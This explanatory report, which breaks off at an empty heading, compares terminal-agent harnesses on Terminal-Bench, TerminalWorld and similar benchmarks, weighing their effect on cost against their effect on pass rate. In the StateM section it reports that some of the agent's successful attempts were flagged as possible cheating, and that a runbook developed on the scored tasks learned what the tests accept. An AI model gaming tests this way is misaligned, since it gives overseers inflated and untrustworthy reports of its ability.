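# Do Agent Harnesses Change Cost More Than Capability on Terminal Tasks?

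## Terminal tasks, harnesses and the two things being compared

A terminal agent is a language model that works on a computer by typing commands and reading the output. The model only takes in and produces text, so separate software, called the harness, passes its commands to the computer, returns the output, controls how much of the history the model receives, and ends the attempt. Other writers call the harness a scaffold or an agent framework. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses, and a developer can often run the same model in several of them.

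People disagree about what the choice of harness affects. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that harnesses mainly change what a solution costs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, treats performance as a property of the model and harness together, and cites early work in which a redesigned interface substantially raised a fixed model's score. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but it also arises because people use "capability" for different measurements, which makes the definitions especially important.

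### One task from start to finish

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a terminal task as an instruction in plain language, a container (a sealed-off Linux system with the necessary files and programs), a reference solution that the agent never sees, a set of tests, and limits on processor, memory and time.

Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a results page from a company that benchmarks models, includes an example task. The agent must train a fastText model, a small and fast text classifier, on a folder of Yelp reviews. The model must be under 150 MB, reach at least 0.62 accuracy on a private test set, and be saved at /app/model.bin.

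Suppose the harness is Terminus 2, written by the makers of the Terminal-Bench test sets. It sends the model the instruction, and the model replies with structured text containing commands, perhaps to list the data folder and print a few reviews. Terminus 2 types these as keystrokes into a terminal session, waits, and sends back the text on the screen. The model then replies with more commands to convert the files, start a training run and check the size of the result. If the harness can't parse a reply, it sends a warning and requests another. If the conversation nearly fills the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once), the harness replaces the older history with a summary. In the setup of Chu and colleagues, this continues with no cap on turns until the model signals that it has finished, the time limit expires or an unrecoverable error occurs.

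Then a test script inspects the container and writes a score. The scoring is all or nothing, so a classifier with an accuracy of 0.61 scores zero, just as an empty folder would. An attempt that runs out of time can still pass, because the script grades whatever state the agent left behind. Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of the timed-out attempts they graded passed. The fastText task is very hard, though it looks modest, and only about one attempt in thirty succeeded across all their pairings of model and harness.

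### Harbor and the test sets

Harbor is usually the program that starts the containers, launches the chosen harness with the chosen model and runs the tests. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) announced its release alongside the second version of the benchmark. Harbor can run thousands of containers in the cloud, and it collects cost and counts of tokens, the word fragments in which providers count and bill text, where the harness reports them. Harbor's documentation calls it the "official harness" for Terminal-Bench 2.0, but "harness" there means the test machinery, and the agent's harness is a separate program that Harbor launches.

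Five test sets supply most of the evidence on harnesses:

- Terminal-Bench 2.0, from November 2025, has 89 handmade tasks in areas such as software engineering, security and scientific computing.
- Terminal-Bench 2.1, from May 2026, has the same 89 tasks with repairs to 28 of them.
- Terminal-Bench Pro is a larger set in the same style from a different team.
- TerminalWorld has 1,530 tasks that Chu and colleagues reconstructed from developers' public recordings of their terminal sessions; the published comparisons use a hand-checked subset of 200.
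- SWE-bench asks for fixes to reported problems in existing code repositories, and serves as a comparison from outside terminal work proper.

Terminal-Bench 3.0 has since been released, and Vals AI no longer runs new models on 2.1. But versions 2.0 and 2.1 are still better for separating the harness's effect from the model's, because the launch results for 3.0 give only one harness per model.

### Kinds of harness

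A minimal harness gives the model little more than a shell (the program that interprets commands) and a loop. Terminus 2's only tool is a terminal session. The Terminal-Bench team kept its predecessor, Terminus, simple so that it would not favour any one maker's models. They needed a neutral harness because some agents, including Claude Code, did not support arbitrary models. mini-SWE-agent, a pared-down descendant of the research harness SWE-agent, is the other common minimal harness.

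Full open-source harnesses add more components. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenHands as coordinating a terminal, code execution, a browser and other tools over one shared workspace. OpenCode and Goose are also full open-source harnesses, with their own toolsets and support for models from several makers.

Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are native assistants, meaning they come from the companies that make the models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, respectively). They bring their own tools and manage their own context. Whether an assistant is native also depends on the model it runs. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1 includes Claude Code running GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and that pairing is not native.

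Orchestration is extra control added to any of these, such as a planner that divides the work, subagents that take pieces of it, a rater that picks among candidate answers, staged checks, or automatic retries. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for one case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by itself and 91.9 in a mode that adds subagents. That gain of about three points is hard to interpret without knowing what the subagents cost.

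Harnesses also differ in where they run. Terminus 2 runs outside the task's container and needs only a working shell inside it, while most other harnesses must first be installed in the container. On an old enough Linux image, the installation fails and the agent never starts. Chu and colleagues found such images in roughly a tenth of their tasks. This is an infrastructure error, meaning that the test setup failed rather than the agent. A benchmark that counts it as a wrong answer lowers the harness's score for something unrelated to how well the harness works.

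### What gets counted

The pass rate is the share of tasks solved with one attempt at each, or the average of that share over several attempts. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard uses five attempts per task. Differences between pass rates are in percentage points, or "points" for short, so a rise from 70% to 75% is five points.

Coverage, also written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the standard estimate, which Buchanan and colleagues use, is

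pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all turn out to be failures. One success in five gives a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@3 of 60%.

A budget is the limit on time, tokens, steps or money for one attempt. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, each task's contributor set its limits based on their own resource use, so the default budget depends partly on who wrote the task.

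At each turn, the harness normally sends the model the whole conversation again, including the instruction and every earlier command and output. By the twentieth turn, most of the input is text that the provider has already processed. Providers discount this repeated text through prompt caching, so two harnesses that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts.

Failed attempts also cost money, and someone who wants a task done pays for them. Cost per solved task takes this in by dividing all spending on a task set by the number of tasks solved, which comes to

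cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ pass rate

An agent that costs $1 per attempt and passes half the time costs $2 per solved task. The table applies the formula to Vals AI's results for two models, each run in Terminus 2 and in its maker's assistant.

| Model | Harness | Pass rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Terminus 2 | 71.9% | $2.41 | $3.35 |
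| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 69.7% | $0.97 | $1.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | Terminus 2 | 76.4% | $0.74 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 57.3% | $0.65 | $1.13 |

These numbers illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence about which harness is better. On Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard, the native assistant scores higher with both models, 78.9% to 74.6% for Opus 4.8 and 83.4% to 78.2% for GPT-5.5. Different settings could explain the difference. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that some of these tools fix or adjust a model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator cannot correct.

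### Three meanings of "capability"

Claims that a harness makes a model more capable nearly always rely on a pass rate at the default budget. That rate depends on both what the agent can do and how fast it does it. A harness that needs twenty minutes for a job with a fifteen-minute limit will usually fail, even if it was heading for a correct answer. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. The share was 68% under Claude Code and 18% under Gemini CLI. A user with a deadline may reasonably care about this combination of ability and speed, but the pass rate can't show whether the slower harness was unable to solve the task or was merely cut off.

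Measuring pass rates under a generous time limit removes most of that problem, because agents then seldom fail for lack of time. Buchanan and colleagues extended the limit to as much as 32 times the original. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task the same eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely reach.

Coverage over many attempts separates unreliability from inability. Suppose two harnesses both score 50%, but with the first the model solves the same half of the tasks every time, while with the second it has an even chance on every task. After five attempts, coverage is still 50% with the first and about 97% with the second. A weakness of coverage is that a user without a test script may be unable to tell which of the five attempts worked.

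The claim that harnesses don't change capability should be read as a claim about a capability ceiling, which is what a model can solve in a given harness when time, tokens and attempts no longer limit it. Only the pass rate at a generous budget and coverage over many attempts provide evidence about that ceiling. Even these give only a lower bound, since more time or another attempt might have succeeded. A gain at the default budget could mean either that the ceiling is higher or that the model can solve the same tasks within a smaller budget.

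### What "more" could mean

Asking whether harnesses change cost *more* than capability requires a common unit, but changes in pass rate are given in percentage points and changes in cost as multiples. In the table, when Opus 4.8 moves from Terminus 2 to Claude Code, its pass rate falls by 2.3 points and its cost per attempt falls by a factor of 2.5. Most people would call the change in cost bigger, but if the pass rate had fallen by ten points, there would be no obvious way to decide which change was bigger.

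One solution is to convert everything into cost per solved task and work out how much of the change came from each side. Because that cost is a quotient, the logarithms of the two ratios add up:

log(change in cost per solved task) = log(change in cost per attempt) − log(change in pass rate)

For Opus 4.8, the cost term has a size of 0.91 and the pass-rate term a size of 0.03, so cost per attempt accounts for about 97% of the change. For GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark, switching from Codex CLI to Terminus 2 gives a cost term of 0.13 and a pass-rate term of 0.29, so the pass rate accounts for about 69%. The two terms have opposite effects for both models, so the shares compare their absolute sizes.

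This cost-share scale leans towards "mostly cost" when pass rates are already high. The best score on the Vals AI page is 87.6%, so a harness that raised it to 100% would cut cost per solved task by only about 12% with cost per attempt unchanged. Changes in cost per attempt have no comparable limit. The scale also values a solved task at what it cost to solve. If a harness solves a task that previously could not be solved at any price, the scale only adds one solved task to the denominator, which understates the value to someone who needs that task done.

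The alternative is to compare the effect of changing the harness with the effect of changing the model. Replacing Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2 raises the pass rate by 4.5 points and cuts the cost per attempt by a factor of 3.3. Changing the harness for Opus 4.8 had about half as large an effect on pass rate and, on a logarithmic scale, about three quarters as large an effect on cost. By this measure, the harness still changes cost more than capability, but by a much smaller margin than 97 to 3.

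How large the harness effect looks next to the model effect depends on which models are swapped. Replacing Opus 4.8 with the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lowers the pass rate by 28 points, so a harness effect of two points looks very small in comparison. A fair comparison uses models that a buyer would seriously choose between. It should also examine each pairing of model and harness separately. Buchanan and colleagues cite the original Terminal-Bench paper's finding that the harness matters less than the model on average, but add that this average hides harness gaps of around 20 points for some models.

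## The case that harnesses mainly change cost

A shell gives a model access to every program on the machine. Claude Code has tools for reading, searching and editing files, but a model in a minimal harness can do the same work with commands such as grep and sed. A richer harness may therefore save the model some steps, but on this view it rarely lets the model complete a task it otherwise couldn't, because the knowledge and planning come from the model. The harness has more effect on cost, because it controls how much text goes to the model at each turn and influences the number of turns.

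The main evidence from terminal tasks comes from Chu and colleagues. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 in four harnesses, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in two each, on the 200 hand-checked TerminalWorld tasks. They argue that the harness affects performance but does not substantially change the model's capability ceiling, and they advise harness designers to cut wasted exploration rather than add orchestration.

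They also found that, on solved tasks, the median overlap between the agent's commands and those in the reference solution was only 21.4%. In one task, which involved extracting login details from recorded network traffic, the reference solution used a program called ettercap, while agents used tshark and some Python. If most tasks can be solved in several ways, the tools a harness offers should matter less.

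### The TerminalWorld numbers

The fourth column of the table below shows the number of solved tasks divided by the number of attempts in which the agent started, so it excludes infrastructure errors.

| Model | Harness | Pass rate | Pass rate without errors | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminus 2 | 62.5% | 64.8% | $63.47 | $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 58.0% | 60.7% | $105.12 | $0.91 |
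| Claude Opus 4.7 | mini-SWE-agent | 52.0% | 59.8% | $56.94 | $0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 45.0% | 57.3% | $371.21 | $4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminus 2 | 55.0% | 57.0% | $56.82 | $0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 56.0% | 59.6% | $85.90 | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | Terminus 2 | 53.5% | 56.6% | $100.28 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 48.5% | 56.1% | $128.80 | $1.33 |

Moving Opus 4.7 from Terminus 2 to Claude Code multiplies total spending by 1.66 and lowers the pass rate from 62.5% to 58.0%. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending adds 0.50 to the cost per solved task and the lower pass rate adds 0.07, so spending accounts for about 87% of the increase.

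The same calculation works for each switch away from Terminus 2.

| Model | New harness | Cost per solved task multiplied by | Share from spending | Share from spending, errors left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 1.78 | 87% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | mini-SWE-agent | 1.08 | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 8.12 | 84% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 1.48 | 96% | 91% |
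| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 1.42 | 72% | 97% |

Four of the five harness switches changed cost far more than pass rate. The exception is the switch between two minimal harnesses, Terminus 2 and mini-SWE-agent. Excluding errors, their costs per attempt are within 1% of each other, so nearly all of the small remaining difference comes from the pass rate.

Gemini CLI is probably the clearest evidence that harnesses mainly change cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro took four times as many turns and used four times as many tokens in Gemini CLI as in Terminus 2, but its pass rate was only one point higher.

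Harnesses also differ in how their cost splits between successful and failed attempts. With GPT-5.5, a successful attempt cost $0.22 in Terminus 2 and $0.75 in Codex CLI. But a failed attempt cost $0.93 in Terminus 2 and $0.73 in Codex CLI, because failed attempts in Terminus 2 used more than a million tokens on average. If those averages held on a harder set of tasks, Codex CLI would be cheaper per attempt once the pass rate fell below about 27%. So even where the harness mainly changes cost, which harness is cheaper can depend on the tasks.

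The harness's effects on pass rate and cost can also be compared with the effects of changing the model. Across the four harnesses with Opus 4.7, the pass rate without errors varied by 7.5 points and the cost per solved task varied by a factor of about 8. Chu and colleagues also ran eight models in Terminus 2, where the same measures varied by 14 points and a factor of about 8.4. So the choice of harness changed the pass rate about half as much as the choice of model did, and changed cost about as much.

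The published numbers support the "mostly cost" view on both scales, but the second result depends almost entirely on OpenHands. Without it, the three remaining harnesses span 5 points in pass rate and a factor of 1.8 in cost. The cost difference is then about 27% of the model effect on a logarithmic scale, while the pass-rate difference is 36% of the model effect.

### The OpenHands bill

OpenHands used fewer tokens per attempt than Claude Code but cost 3.5 times as much in total. Dividing each harness's total cost by its total tokens gives its average price per token.

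| Harness, with Claude Opus 4.7 | Attempts that started | Tokens per attempt | Implied price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 191 | 667,700 | $0.82 |
| Terminus 2 | 193 | 261,500 | $1.26 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 174 | 206,400 | $1.59 |
| OpenHands | 157 | 410,900 | $5.75 |

All four harnesses used the same model, so the average price per token could differ only because of the share of tokens that were output and the share of input that got the caching discount. Anthropic's list price for Opus 4.7 is $5 per million tokens of ordinary input and $25 per million of output, with a 90% discount on input read from the cache. The other three harnesses averaged less than $5 per million tokens, so they must have used caching. The OpenHands figure is what one would expect if it used no caching and slightly under 4% of its tokens were output.

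That is an inference, because the appendix by Chu and colleagues lists the temperature, turn limit and other settings but doesn't mention caching. Their cost figures for OpenHands are also slightly inconsistent: the averages for passed and failed attempts imply a total of about $338 rather than $371. Even the lower total implies a price of $5.24 per million tokens, so the conclusion is the same.

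If OpenHands's tokens had cost as much as those of Terminus 2 or mini-SWE-agent, its total would have been between about $81 and $102, or $0.90 to $1.14 per solved task, close to Claude Code's $0.91. Cost would then vary across harnesses by a factor of about two rather than eight. Changing the harness would have moved cost about a third as much as changing the model, and the pass rate about half as much. By this measure, the harness would affect the pass rate more than cost, the reverse of the original result.

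OpenHands does cost more for anyone who runs it in the same configuration, without caching. But users can often fix a missing caching discount without changing harness, and the missing discount is weak evidence of how much work the harness makes the model do. Other comparisons also put OpenHands's cost much closer to that of its rivals. In a test on banking work, described at the end of this section, it cost 1.3 and 2.1 times as much as OpenCode with two different models.

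The lower price would also reduce spending's share of the change from Terminus 2 to OpenHands, from 84% to between 43% and 59%. With errors left out, the share would fall from 94% to between 79% and 85%. The results for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI don't depend on OpenHands.

### Errors and the capability ceiling

Raw pass rates with Opus 4.7 range from 45.0% to 62.5%, but most of that 17.5-point gap comes from infrastructure errors. The agent never started on 43 of the 200 tasks in OpenHands and 26 in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 9 in Claude Code and 7 in Terminus 2. This was mainly because harnesses failed to install on old Linux images, though some containers also took too long to start.

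Leaving out the errors reduces the gap to 7.5 points, but each harness is then scored on a different set of tasks. If the old images contained harder tasks, skipping them helps OpenHands. Its true pass rate could be anywhere from 45.0% to 66.5%, depending on how many of its 43 missing tasks it would have solved. Comparing the harnesses only on tasks that started in all four would be fairer. Chu and colleagues do this when they compare models by type of task, using 179 tasks, but not when they compare harnesses.

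Chance is another problem, since each harness attempted each task only once. With 200 tasks and a pass rate around 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so chance could easily produce the gap between Terminus 2 and Claude Code. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that on code-repair tasks, changing the harness flips about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. This helps the "mostly cost" view, because there may be no real difference in pass rate to explain. But a sample this small could also miss a difference of several points, so the results don't show that the harnesses are equal.

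TerminalWorld's harness comparison has no repeated attempts and no runs with a larger budget, which is the main gap in the evidence for the claim about the capability ceiling.

The lack of runs with a longer time limit probably matters little for TerminalWorld, where timeouts were rare, although they were common among failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With Opus 4.7, only one or two failures in each harness were timeouts. Gemini CLI had the most timeouts, six, and its pass rate would have risen by only three points if extra time had turned them all into passes. These pass rates are therefore closer than the usual Terminal-Bench scores to what the agents would achieve without a time limit.

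The lack of repeated attempts is more serious. Suppose Opus 4.7 solves 60% of the tasks in each of two harnesses. It could be solving the same tasks in both, or each harness could make different tasks solvable. In the second case, the choice of harness would change capability a great deal, but the pass rates would still be equal. Repeated attempts would distinguish the two cases, because a task that fails ten times in one harness and succeeds ten times in the other is unlikely to do so by luck.

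There is also some reason to think a harness could help with tasks the model currently fails. In 55.3% of the failed attempts that Chu and colleagues analysed, the agent never tried a specialised program that the reference solution used. In one case, an agent had to produce a file in DjVu, a format for scanned documents. It built the file's binary structure by hand over 56 turns, although two programs for making such files were already installed. A harness that listed the installed programs at the start might have prevented this. We can only guess whether it would have raised the pass rate, but such failures don't look like a fixed limit of the model.

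A study of terminal tasks by Vats and Golev also supports the cost view. According to Liu and Han, it found differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses and a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. Like TerminalWorld, the study ran each combination once.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

Three larger comparisons point to the same conclusion, although none is strictly a terminal test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 642 repairs to existing code repositories. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) used 100 investment-banking assignments, in which the agent produces spreadsheets, slides and reports that another model grades. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) used professional tasks that mix typed commands with graphical programs, and a smaller Linux-only set that harnesses without a graphical interface can attempt.

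The table gives the spread between the best and worst harness for each model. For Agents' Last Exam, the cost figures are sums across the three difficulty tiers, which share a few tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Harnesses | Spread in pass rate or score | Highest cost ÷ lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | GLM-5.3 | 3 | 0.9 points | about 1.1 (tokens per solved task) |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | 3 | 1.7 points | 2.0 (tokens per solved task) |
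| BankerToolBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.3 points | 1.3 (dollars, two harnesses) |
| BankerToolBench | GPT-5.2 | 3 | 2.2 points | 2.1 (dollars, two harnesses) |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | 5 | 4.9 points | 3.2 (dollars) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 7.2 points | 1.7 (dollars) |
| Agents' Last Exam, Linux only | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 7.7 points | 4.6 (dollars) |

Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, a harness with separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Its pass rates were similar, at 97.5% and 96.0% respectively. With GLM-5.3, the same harnesses made little difference to either tokens or pass rate, so a harness that halves token use for one model may save almost nothing with another.

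Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in outcomes came from each source. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29% and the pairing of model and harness for 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation between runs of the same task.

Even a large difference in pass rate explains little of the variance in pass-or-fail outcomes, so the harness's 0.29% share does not by itself show that harnesses have little effect. If agents solved 45% of tasks with one harness and 55% with another, the harness would explain only 1% of the variance. Comparing the harness with the model is more useful. The model's share is about nine times as large, and because variance uses squared differences, this means that pass rates differed about three times as much between models as between harnesses.

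The tasks were also too easy to show much difference between harnesses. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% in every harness. Inkling, a third model with more room to improve, solved 84.1% in Pi, 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 91.6% in OpenCode. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of about 22 points. Kimi K3's gap was four tasks and GLM-5.3's was one. So the small average effect includes one model for which the harness made a substantial difference, especially on the hardest tasks.

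BankerToolBench has the best evidence that scores can stay nearly the same while cost changes, because Lau and colleagues ran each pairing of model and harness three times. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 in OpenHands, OpenCode and Goose, with standard deviations of one point or less. GPT-5.2 cost $2.32 per run in OpenHands and $1.10 in OpenCode, yet scored slightly lower in OpenHands. Goose didn't report costs.

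The run records help explain the extra expense. In OpenHands, GPT-5.2 tended to write one large script and then spend most of its time debugging it. One Goose run made more than 130 tool calls over 50 minutes, including repeated searches for companies no longer listed on the stock market. OpenCode's runs generally proceeded in smaller steps.

But these scores give partial credit, usually against more than 100 criteria per task, while terminal tasks are normally pass or fail. Two harnesses could have the same average score even if one produced more finished work. The bankers who reviewed outputs from two of the strongest models rated none of the outputs ready to send without changes, so this benchmark provides little evidence about whether a harness helps a model produce finished work.

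Agents' Last Exam compares the effects of harnesses and models more directly. GPT-5.5 scored between 19.1% and 24.0% in five harnesses, a range of 4.9 points. In a single harness, OpenClaw, fourteen models scored between 4.3% and 21.1%, a range of 16.8 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that, among well-engineered systems, scores vary roughly three times as much with the choice of model as with the choice of harness. They also built a version of OpenClaw with only the basic components. GPT-5.5 scored 23.0% in it and 21.1% in the full version, which supports the idea that a fairly simple harness is enough.

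The threefold figure is probably too high, since a range tends to grow with the number of things compared. If models and harnesses varied equally and followed a normal distribution, the range across fourteen models would still be about 1.5 times the range across five harnesses. Adjusting for this lowers the ratio from 3.4 to about 2.3.

Cost per solved task varied by a factor of about 2.7 across the five harnesses and about 45 across the fourteen models. On a logarithmic scale, the harness effect on cost was about 26% of the model effect on cost, while the harness effect on pass rate was about 29% of the model effect on pass rate. By this measure, harnesses didn't change cost more than capability, relative to the effect of models on each.

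The cost-share scale gives mixed results on the same benchmark. With GPT-5.5, Codex solved 3.3 points more than Cursor, a commercial coding assistant, at 3.2 times the total cost, so spending accounts for about 89% of the difference in cost per solved task. The effect of spending is even clearer in the Linux-only set, the closest of these comparisons to terminal work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 13.3% of tasks in the ForgeCode harness and 13.2% in the Hermes harness, but Hermes cost 4.6 times as much. In OpenHands, the same model passed only 9.0% and cost 1.7 times as much as in ForgeCode. Spending accounts for about 58% of the difference in cost per solved task between OpenHands and ForgeCode, and the pass rate accounts for the other 42%.

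Claude Opus 4.7 is the strongest counterexample. It passed 13.2% of the full set in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, while total spending was only 4% higher in Cursor. The difference in pass rate accounts for about 91% of the difference in cost per solved task. The gap in pass rate is roughly eleven tasks out of 152, and Liu and Han note that each combination had only one run, so some of it may be luck. But if even half of the gap is real, switching to Cursor let Opus 4.7 solve noticeably more tasks for almost the same money.

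## The case that a better harness raises what a model can do

Agents often fail at a task even though the model can do each step of it. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study in which models rewrite their own harnesses, gives an example from Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one run, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, had to produce a script that extracts data. It wrote the script, hit errors while editing it, deleted the file and stopped. A revised harness responded to tool errors by reminding the model to create any missing file immediately. With that reminder, the model rewrote the script, fixed its parsing and checked the output.

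People who think harnesses raise capability say that models often fail because they lose track of what they have done, skip checks they are able to make, or stop too early, and that software can prevent much of this without changing the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim, arguing that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among models of similar strength.

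Supporters of this view argue that the harness controls what information the model receives and retains, so the model can correct an error only if the harness reports it. A stronger model makes fewer errors, they argue, but its response to an error still depends on the harness. This understates what a model can do with a shell, since it can keep notes in a file and run its own tests. But a model may not always take these steps, while a harness can require them every time.

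They also say that an experiment with several models in several harnesses would prove them wrong if scores varied more between models than between harnesses. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 results in the previous section meet that condition, since the model explained about four times as much of the variation as the harness and the pairing combined. But one of the three models was clearly weaker than the others, so a defender of their claim could reply that the models weren't similar enough.

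### How StateM works

The most detailed case for this view comes from *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which adds a control layer of the same name to Codex CLI. The layer uses a runbook, a text file that divides a job into phases such as planning, execution, review and handoff. The runbook lists the permitted moves between phases, the instructions for each phase and the checks the agent must pass before leaving it. Within a phase, the agent works as it normally would.

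To change phase, the agent types a "goto" command. StateM then takes these steps:

1. It confirms that the runbook permits the move.
2. It runs the exit checks for the current phase.
3. It saves the agent's progress.
4. It tests any conditions attached to that particular move.
5. It records the new phase.
6. It shows the agent the instructions for that phase.

If a step before the fifth fails, the agent stays where it is and can see what went wrong. The runbook can also send the agent back, for example from review to execution when a test fails.

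The checks differ in how much they prove. StateM can run a command or confirm that a file exists and isn't empty, which gives evidence independent of the agent. With a checklist, the agent only confirms that it did something, and it may be mistaken. None of the checks can cover a requirement that neither the runbook nor the agent has written down.

StateM keeps the current phase, the history and the results of checks outside the model's context. After a restart or a summary of the conversation, the agent can look these up instead of reconstructing them from a long transcript. If the agent tries to stop early, StateM returns the list of unfinished obligations and prompts it to continue, unless something outside the agent's control is blocking the work. StateM can't recover work that the agent never saved.

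In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to set up a Git server that publishes pushed files on a website. With GPT-5.5, Codex alone could configure the separate parts but failed all five attempts because it didn't reliably test the whole system in its final state. When the StateM runbook required the agent to clone the repository, commit a change, push it and fetch the resulting page before handing over the work, all five attempts passed.

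### StateM's scores and costs

Each score below comes from five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Qin and colleagues developed the runbook with GPT-5.5 and then used it unchanged with the other models, except in the last row.

| Model | Without StateM | With StateM | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 92.1% | +9.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.9% | 95.3% | +10.4 |
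| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.7% | 85.4% | +8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.7% | 82.0% | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adapted runbook | 82.7% | 88.1% | +5.4 |

The 95.3% for Sol is a raw score. Reviewers flagged nine of the successful attempts as possible cheating, and Qin and colleagues agree that four shouldn't count. Removing those four lowers the score to 94.4%, and removing all nine lowers it to 93.3%. Review also lowered the score of a public submission that used Sol with Codex, an ordinary harness, from 83.4% to 76.2%.

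The comparison is weaker in its baselines, which for the GPT models are published scores rather than new runs. The GPT-5.5 baseline used Codex version 0.125.0, while the Sol run with StateM used version 0.144.1, so ordinary updates to Codex may have produced some of the gains. Qin and colleagues did run the DeepSeek baseline themselves, and the unchanged runbook didn't improve on it.

The results for individual tasks give some evidence about the capability ceiling. With GPT-5.5, StateM added 40 successes across 445 attempts. Qin and colleagues list twelve tasks with notable gains, totaling 35 extra successes. Nineteen of these were on tasks that Codex alone already solved at least once in five attempts, so StateM improved reliability there. The other sixteen were on four tasks that Codex alone never solved.

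Those four tasks are the best evidence in the study that a harness can raise what a model can do. Five failures don't show that an agent can't do a task, since an agent with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time. But going from no successes to five, as happened on two of the tasks, is hard to explain by luck.

StateM's effect on cost is less clear because there is no matching cost for Sol at the same reasoning effort without StateM. The Sol run with StateM cost $1,062.95, or about $2.51 per solved task. The nearest comparison is the public Codex submission, which used a different effort setting. It scored 83.4% before review and cost $574.68, or about $1.55 per solved task. The StateM run cost 1.85 times as much, and its pass rate was 1.14 times as high. On the cost-share scale, spending accounts for about 82% of that change. So even one of the strongest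 results for the capability view may involve a bigger change in cost than in pass rate, although the scale undervalues tasks that no amount of spending solved before.

Qin and colleagues also advertise a frontier-level run for $15. This is the DeepSeek run, which cost $15.20 after $37.02 was spent adapting the runbook. The Codex submission with Sol cost about 38 times the $15.20, but most of that difference probably comes from the model. DeepSeek scored 82.7% even without StateM, nearly as high as the Codex submission. Without a cost for the DeepSeek baseline, we can't tell whether StateM made DeepSeek cheaper or more expensive to run.

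### Lessons from the test itself

Qin and colleagues improved the runbook by studying failures on the same 89 tasks they later used to score it. They barred it from using hidden tests, published solutions or task names, but repeated feedback about which attempts passed can still reveal what a test checks.

They describe such a case themselves in the DNA insertion tasks, where several insertion points are valid but the tests accept only the leftmost one, and the instructions don't mention this. After enough failures, the runbook could steer the agent to the accepted answer. One of these tasks, dna-insert, is among the four that went from no successes to some, and it accounts for five of the extra passes. Similarly, the instructions for the video tasks don't fully specify how precisely the agent must identify a frame, and the supervising agent added default precision values after seeing how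 the benchmark behaved.

The gains for Sol and Luna came from running new models on old tasks, so they don't settle the matter. For new tasks, Qin and colleagues used BusinessBench, which covers work such as approving budgets, operating machines and managing an online shop's stock. They wrote a separate runbook for each of six kinds of task, improved it on development examples, and froze it before testing GPT-5.6 Luna on unseen examples.

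The score rose by 5.64 points on the development examples. On the unseen examples, it rose by 0.55 points when each kind of task had equal weight and by 1.34 points when each example did. Gains on budget approval and machine operation averaged about 10 points, so the other four kinds must have lost about 4 points on average, given the 0.55-point overall gain. Each example was attempted only once, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

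BusinessBench shows that a runbook can help a lot on the examples used to develop it and very little on others of the same kind. But terminal work is different enough that we can't use the small gain on BusinessBench to estimate how much of the nine-point gain on Terminal-Bench would carry over to new terminal tasks. The most useful missing experiment is a test of the Terminal-Bench runbook on terminal tasks that were not used to develop it.

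### What leaderboards can show

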